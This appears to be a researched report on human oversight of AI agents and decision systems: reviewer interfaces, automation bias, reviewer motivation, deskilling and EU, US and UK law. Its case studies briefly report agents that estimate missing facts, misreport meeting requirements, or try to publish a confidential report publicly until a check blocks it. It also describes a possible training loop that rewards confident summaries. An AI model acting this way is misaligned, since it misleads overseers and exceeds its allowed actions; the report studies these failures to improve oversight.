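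If people mostly check on an agent after it finishes, oversight depends heavily on what they see then. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in three rounds of 12 participants. All were employees of a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two rounds.

In the first round, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Its record listed each action with explanations, summaries and screenshots, and participants found it long and repetitive. They also missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website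 but decided to trust it anyway.

The second round compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to evidence, and a "specification", which listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. For wrong answers, participants' judgements were right 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the links and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right page, but not that it misread the price.

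For the third round, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught (worked out from the published averages) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
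| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy comes from just two judgements, both cases where people using the ordinary record rejected a correct answer. The new display seems to have helped people catch the same number of errors faster, though with so few people the time difference could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying and somewhat better supported.

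The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. Many participants also opened a browser and did the task themselves. This may have hidden some of the display's benefit, since people said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

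The assumptions list may still be worth keeping. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and only two people in the first round noticed. An ordinary record of actions wouldn't show this assumption, because the agent made it by leaving a box unticked.

### Do present designs wear oversight down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that failures like these follow from how developers build agents. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe and accurate, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people approve requests out of habit. As they take less part in the work, they understand less of it, which leaves them least prepared to step in when something unusual happens.

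Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could affect how later agents are trained. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next model on it, training would favour smooth, confident summaries, because tired users approve these more readily than summaries that dwell on uncertainties. Those summaries would make the next user less likely to look closely. The paper describes this loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened. But if most people approve a clearly dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, approvals are a poor measure of whether an action was right.

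Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to follow a plan already under way. They accept that better records and explanations would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because people rarely read every detail and an explanation can itself be wrong. The third round of the Magentic-UI study supports them on this point.

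The most practical reply is that people don't need to follow every action. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving each action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They suggest letting the agent act freely within set limits, grouping related actions so that a person can review them together, and requiring explicit checks before consequential steps. The remaining disagreement is over whether someone who has ignored the last hundred actions can judge the next one properly.

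### Choosing what to review

Selective review needs a rule for which actions a person should review. Two criteria are how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Uploading a report is routine, but publishing a confidential one can't be reliably undone, so the check has to take into account the destination as well as the type of action.

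The confidence required to skip review of an AI's answer should also depend on the cost of an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for setting this threshold. Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves 2% of items wrong. If an error costs $10, review is worthwhile only when the AI's answer is less than 78% likely to be right. If an error costs $1,000, that threshold rises to almost 98%.

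Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check each one. Only 0.8% of nearly a million actions in Anthropic's February 2026 data appeared irreversible, or one in 125, far fewer than the one in 14 that crossed Codex's boundary. But checking only those actions would miss other serious harms. Bad legal advice, for example, can do lasting harm without the AI taking any irreversible action. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* reports that a Stanford group found that users delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the Claude conversations it studied from April and May 2026. This is compatible with the 0.8% figure, which counts single actions rather than whole conversations. An AI model classified the data in both studies, and the Stanford researchers couldn't read the conversations to check its work.

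An agent's stated confidence can also determine which cases a person reviews. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was, and verdicts below a chosen confidence level went to a person. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%, or 96 fewer per 1,000 audits.

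The difference arose because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. The size of the gap is less certain, because systems use a limited number of confidence levels and a small change in the target can send many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet 5 exceeded the target by more than GPT-5.4 did, so its advantage didn't come from lower reliability.

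But no clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the answer would be right 90% of the time after review. They calculated that Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would require about 81%. In the last Magentic-UI study, people judged 73% to 77% of answers correctly. The tasks were different, and recognising a wrong answer is easier than supplying the right one, but reviewers with that accuracy would meet the target with Sonnet 5's arrangement and not with GPT-5.4's.

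## Can people keep doing oversight work well for months?

In the last Magentic-UI experiment, each participant judged eight answers. Someone who oversees an AI for a living may judge that many in an hour, then do the same every working day. Cases that were interesting in the first week become repetitive. A reviewer who corrects an output and never hears what happened next has little reason to keep correcting. Many reviewers also work alone. People who used to do the task themselves may lose the skill they need to notice the AI's mistakes. Practice could instead make reviewers better, but an hour-long laboratory experiment is too short to measure either effect.

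### Why checking an AI can be poor work

Faas and colleagues ran a design exercise with 12 people who had experience of marking, in two groups of three computer science students and two groups of three psychology researchers. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, they spent 20 minutes checking an AI's marking and discussed what they needed. In the second, they built a paper model of the screen they would have liked.

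The groups had four main requirements. They wanted to understand their role, because most had slipped back into marking every test themselves. They wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses and how it reached its marks. They also wanted their work to matter, and they wanted company from other reviewers or from the AI. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well.

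Two groups tried to make the role clearer by leaving out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and keeping only a button to finish the whole task. A button beside each test encourages people to mark each one. But guided workflows rely on such buttons to make sure someone responds to every output, so these groups gave up some coverage for a task that a person could finish.

Faas and colleagues connect the requirements to SMART, a theory of work design that Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight published in 2024. According to the theory, people stay motivated when their work is stimulating, gives them mastery (knowing what the job is and how well they are doing it), leaves them some autonomy, connects them with other people and makes tolerable demands. Faas and colleagues use the theory to derive twelve considerations for designers. The most relevant to long-term oversight are to vary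 the cases, show reviewers what their corrections changed, let them choose how to monitor the AI, and connect them with colleagues and with the people the AI's decisions affect. The workshops didn't test whether following this advice helps.

Motivation can also influence which errors people look for. One participant focused on tests with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another tried to stop the AI from failing students unfairly and enjoyed the work more. A team of reviewers like the second might stay motivated longer but miss most of the over-generous marks.

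### Three months with a learning assistant

The later study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students worked through exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. At five a week each, they would read about 480 conversations in twelve weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors did not read most of them.

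One researcher took notes at the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without joining in. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended workshops after weeks 6 and 12, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them into themes. None of the researchers helped run the course, which made it easier for tutors to complain. In week 9, the researchers changed the interface to address the problems they had found.

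Monotony was a bigger problem than the amount of work. Tutors found the work manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they were tired of reading similar conversations and called the task "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They brought the task up less and less in meetings as the weeks passed. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

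Tutors also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. For the first two months it had none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it influence what students saw. Only one tutor's ratings of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, although people usually feel more competent with practice.

Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, either. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but someone in charge has to choose the standard. Until they do, nobody can calculate a detection rate, because people haven't agreed on which outputs are wrong.

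### Which changes helped

The researchers made six changes, one of them to the assistant itself.

| Change | What it allowed | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and similar criteria | Valued it highly; the task became less dull but still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Posting a conversation, with a comment, for all tutors to see | Valued it highly; one described "a sense of community" |
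| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own feedback | Liked it, but wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Rarely discussed it; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to the student concerned | Some felt they had a more direct effect; it created little connection, as students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Seeing the assistant follow their earlier feedback, with shorter explanations and less revealing hints | Saw more point in the task, but wanted continuous updates |

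Although the tutors approved of the filter, they could use it to pick the conversations that are easiest or most fun to check, as some participants did with tests in the 2025 workshops. The dullest conversations may contain the worst advice. The course could let tutors choose three of their five conversations and assign the other two at random, which would also give a fair estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes.

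After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery. But seven also rated the task no better than before, or worse, at connecting them with others, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise gave them. The page may also have been pleasant without making much difference.

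A study of eight people can uncover problems that a 20-minute exercise would miss, such as interest fading when nothing seems to change, but it can't establish how common those problems are. This study also can't show which of the six changes helped, because they all came at once, tutors had only about three weeks with them, and there was no comparison group. The biggest gap is that nobody counted how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so more contented tutors may not have been better overseers.

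The low stakes also limit how widely the findings apply. A misleading hint about statistics rarely does lasting harm, so the tutors had more reason to wonder whether the work mattered than a nurse checking sepsis alerts would. On the other hand, oversight was a small part of the tutors' varied job. People who do nothing else might tire of it much sooner.

### Does using AI wear away the skill to check it?

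Apart from getting bored, reviewers may forget what a mistake looks like. The best-known evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software helps by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off at random by date. The study compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

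Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with it off. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when similar software was running.

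The use of AI was randomized by date only after the AI was introduced, so other changes between autumn and winter could have affected this comparison. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

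The doubling may matter because it came with a different mix of patients. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients on the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been no busier overall, but their patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

The rate also fell much more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres with high starting rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The same could apply to the women's results.

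Other researchers accept the result but interpret it differently. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to things the software can't do, such as exposing the whole bowel lining to the camera. They consider this unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials.

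*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on loss of skill only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) also tested for it, in Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm rather than confirmed adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

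| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they would normally have improved over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases. They showed no clear improvement once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, which could mean that the AI held back their learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

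Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have been waiting for the AI to draw a box around polyps even when it was off, a habit that fades once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

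Two other studies are more reassuring, but neither is conclusive. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors over three years. In examinations without AI, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results later, but the study included only six people.

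All these figures measure what doctors find when the AI is off, but an overseer mostly works with it on and has to notice what it misses. A doctor who has got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark growths will miss the ones it doesn't mark, just like a doctor who has lost the skill to find them. A more direct test would be to count the growths that doctors find without a prompt while the software is running.

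### Would guided steps or open displays preserve skill better?

The colonoscopy studies can't settle this, because they all tested much the same design, a box that appears automatically and requires no response. None compared it with a display that doctors open themselves or with software that prompts them for their opinion first. Any answer must rest mostly on what we know about practice.

People keep a skill by using it and finding out whether they were right. An open display leaves more of the searching to them, but a dashboard that ranks cases by the AI's own risk score does much of it for them. A guided workflow makes people practice if they have to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and removes that practice if the AI's answer comes first. In Nairobi, AI Consult commented on diagnoses that clinicians had already entered, and the clinicians learned to trigger fewer red warnings. So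 the order of the steps may matter more than whether the tool is a workflow or a dashboard.

However, answering every case first is close to the full re-marking that frustrated the workshop participants. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after it was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations. If they really lost skill, switching the software off isn't enough, and practice probably has to include feedback on what people missed.

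A cheaper arrangement would be to hide the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases until the reviewer has given their own, then show them the correct answer once it is known. Someone who reviews 100 cases a day would give about 200 unaided answers a month. If 80% of them were right, the monthly estimate of the reviewer's unaided accuracy would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a gradual decline would take several months to show up.

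## What do laws and regulators require of an oversight interface?

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. It matters under US rules on clinical software whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation, and under UK data protection law whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision. None of them prescribes a guided workflow or a dashboard. An employer that hides the AI's answer in a tenth of cases, to check how well reviewers do without it, does more than the main laws on AI explicitly require.

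### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is a list of uses, such as assessing benefit claims, job applications and asylum cases, or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A sepsis model would normally belong to the second group, while coding agents mostly fall outside both.

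The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. Guided workflows and dashboards are each suited to different items on this list.

| What overseers must be able to do | Guided workflow | Dashboard |
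|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Poor, because it shows one case at a time | Good, if someone opens it |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Can ask for the person's own answer first, but frequent prompts encourage routine clicking | Can show how often reviewers accepted outputs that proved wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can put the evidence beside each output | Can show how the output compares with other cases |
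| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Good, with a control on each case | Needs a link from the display to each case |
| Stop the system safely | Needs a separate control | A natural place for one |

A high-risk system will therefore usually need both, though different people can use them. In San Diego, for example, nurses answer COMPOSER's pop-ups while its maintainers watch a dashboard.

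The wording on automation bias is weak. Providers have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, which a company might try to satisfy with a slide in a training course, but knowing about a bias doesn't stop people from having it. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is stronger. If most users of an interface accept the system's wrong outputs, the provider will struggle to argue that it meets this requirement.

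Article 14 requires a specific step only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this step as disproportionate for police, migration and border work.

### A duty that has yet to begin

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons are delays in writing technical standards and setting up the national authorities.

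Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis tool in 2031 that nobody has assessed against Article 14. The rule may also discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigns a poor alert screen risks bringing the whole system under the Act.

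The standards matter because Article 14 is general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, which companies can use to show that they comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one for the AI Act in July. The standard covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained harmonised status on 14 October.

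The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August as the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments due by 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, so it accommodates both guided workflows and dashboards. It also has sections on how quickly a person must react, overload, and testing for automation bias. Testing for the bias would go well beyond making people aware of it, but the text could still change in response to comments.

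Until the standard is final, companies have only non-binding advice, such as a guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency. The guide's measures for keeping overseers aware include the interface itself and a "forced error".

### Who builds the screen and who staffs it

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that deployers must follow the provider's instructions and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

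Suppose a provider sells a tool for assessing benefit claims and states in the instructions that a proper review takes five minutes. If the benefits office deploying the tool allows only one minute, the office is at fault. But if the screen doesn't show the applicant's payslip, the provider is at fault, because five minutes won't make up for the missing information. Fault is harder to assign when the provider never states how long a review takes, because the office can then claim that one minute seemed enough.

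The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the AI Act within EU institutions, gives more practical advice in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). This briefing, which also described how Polish managers discouraged advisers from overriding an algorithm, is not official policy or a legal interpretation.

It recommends that interfaces hand over control early enough for people to react and keep information short without oversimplifying it. Even the colour of a displayed decision can encourage people to accept it too quickly. For important decisions, it suggests that a second person check the first person's work, or that two people judge the case without seeing each other's answers, which removes the temptation to agree with a colleague.

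Training should include examples of the system's failures, since people who have seen them may show less automation bias. Operators also need to know whether false alarms or missed cases are worse in their setting. A bank may worry about blocking honest customers, while a cancer clinic worries more about missed tumours.

The European Union briefing says that operators must have the authority to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. It describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom got recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A better interface would have done little for them, or for staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, who were supposed to check automated debt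 notices sent to welfare recipients but had performance targets that rewarded them for the number of notices.

### The US test: can a clinician check the basis in time?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require anyone to oversee clinical software, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. One of the conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies the exemption. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports it.

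Time pressure can rule out the exemption, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The guidance's 2022 edition gave an alert for stroke or sepsis as an example of software that remains a device. A pop-up like COMPOSER's would therefore fail this condition however well it explained the score, and so would a dashboard showing the same score for the same decision. A list that pharmacists work through over a day would be more likely to meet it, whether they open the list themselves or the software shows them each patient in turn.

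Software that fails the test is still allowed, but its developer has to meet the rules for medical devices, which can include showing the FDA that the product is safe and effective. This division is sensible because it requires more evidence where clinicians have the least time to catch mistakes.

The condition's weakness is that it concerns what clinicians can do, so developers don't need records of what clinicians did. A clinician can also have access to the basis of a recommendation and still be misled by it. The Supervisor's briefing cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

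### The UK test: did a person really take part?

Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

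The UK's data protection regulator says in its guidance that reviewers must weigh the AI's recommendation against other information and have the authority and competence to reject it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

A guided workflow can satisfy this test if it gives the reviewer the file, enough time and a real choice. That is harder to argue when rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, as it reportedly does in the Home Office's immigration tool. A dashboard of overall results isn't enough by itself, because a human has to be involved in the decision about each particular person. A manager who notices that refusals have doubled this week is doing useful oversight, but hasn't taken part in any of those decisions.

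The UK test also gives organisations a reason to describe a quick click as meaningful human involvement, because that would let them avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. Records of what reviewers did are the main protection against this.

### Records that can mislead

Override rates are the easiest record to collect. The Supervisor's briefing reports that Spanish police agreed with VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers deferred to the algorithm or that it was usually right.

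Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50. A careless reviewer overrides 50 at random, which on average catches two or three errors and rejects 47 or 48 correct recommendations. Both have an override rate of 5%, so the rate doesn't show which reviewer did better. A target for overrides would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting any recommendations.

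Time records are better evidence that a case was not properly reviewed than that it was. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process, but nobody can read a patient's file in that time. A record of five minutes is weak evidence of a proper review, since the reviewer may have been on the phone. An expert may need only 20 seconds for a simple case, and if an employer sets a minimum time, some people will leave the window open until it has passed.

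Tests with known errors measure detection directly, and the UK regulator's audit guidance similarly suggests giving reviewers misleading data to see whether they disagree with the AI. But the organisation usually writes its own test and can make it easy. Small tests are also imprecise, since a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 86%. And a test can't show whether someone who spots a real error will dare to override the AI when a manager has asked for faster decisions.

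A second person can produce a more convincing record by re-examining a random sample of the cases in which reviewers accepted the AI's answer, without seeing that answer. In the invented example, 100 recommendations accepted by the perfect reviewer would contain no errors, while 100 accepted by the careless one would contain about five. This check takes more time, and it comes too late for the people in the sample whom an error has already harmed. It also works badly where experts disagree about the right answer.

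Guided workflows have an unfair advantage when regulators ask for records. They record who clicked what, and when, for every case, whereas a dashboard's log may show only that someone opened it. A person who reviews cases carefully on a dashboard can therefore look less compliant than someone who accepts every recommendation in a guided workflow without checking it.

### Do these rules protect people or supply someone to blame?

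The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also found that Uber hadn't done enough to keep its drivers attentive. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

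Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that their presence makes faulty systems look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the law requires someone who can override an AI system, but that the systems penalise that person. She objects that the model determines what counts as normal correction from a user, who may have no choice but to start over.

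In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects that Article 14 focuses on one person and one machine. Reviewers also learn from colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A stop button doesn't make up for the risk that an AI that sounds certain may discourage reviewers from asking a colleague for advice.

There is still a good case for keeping the rules. The AI Act puts its duties on companies and public bodies, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An overloaded employee can point to the deployer's duty to provide support, though other laws may still expose that employee to discipline or a lawsuit. Article 14 also describes oversight as a guard against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to make up for an inaccurate model. Even a reviewer who catches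 only half of the errors spares many people a wrong decision.

Green would require organisations to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively. The Supervisor's briefing also favours review before deployment, and recommends that investigators ask why an operator had too many alerts to handle, rather than why the operator missed one. The same principle should apply when organisations test their reviewers. If reviewers catch only a third of planted errors, the organisation should first change the screen, the workload or the model. If the result doesn't improve, the organisation should stop claiming that its oversight is effective.
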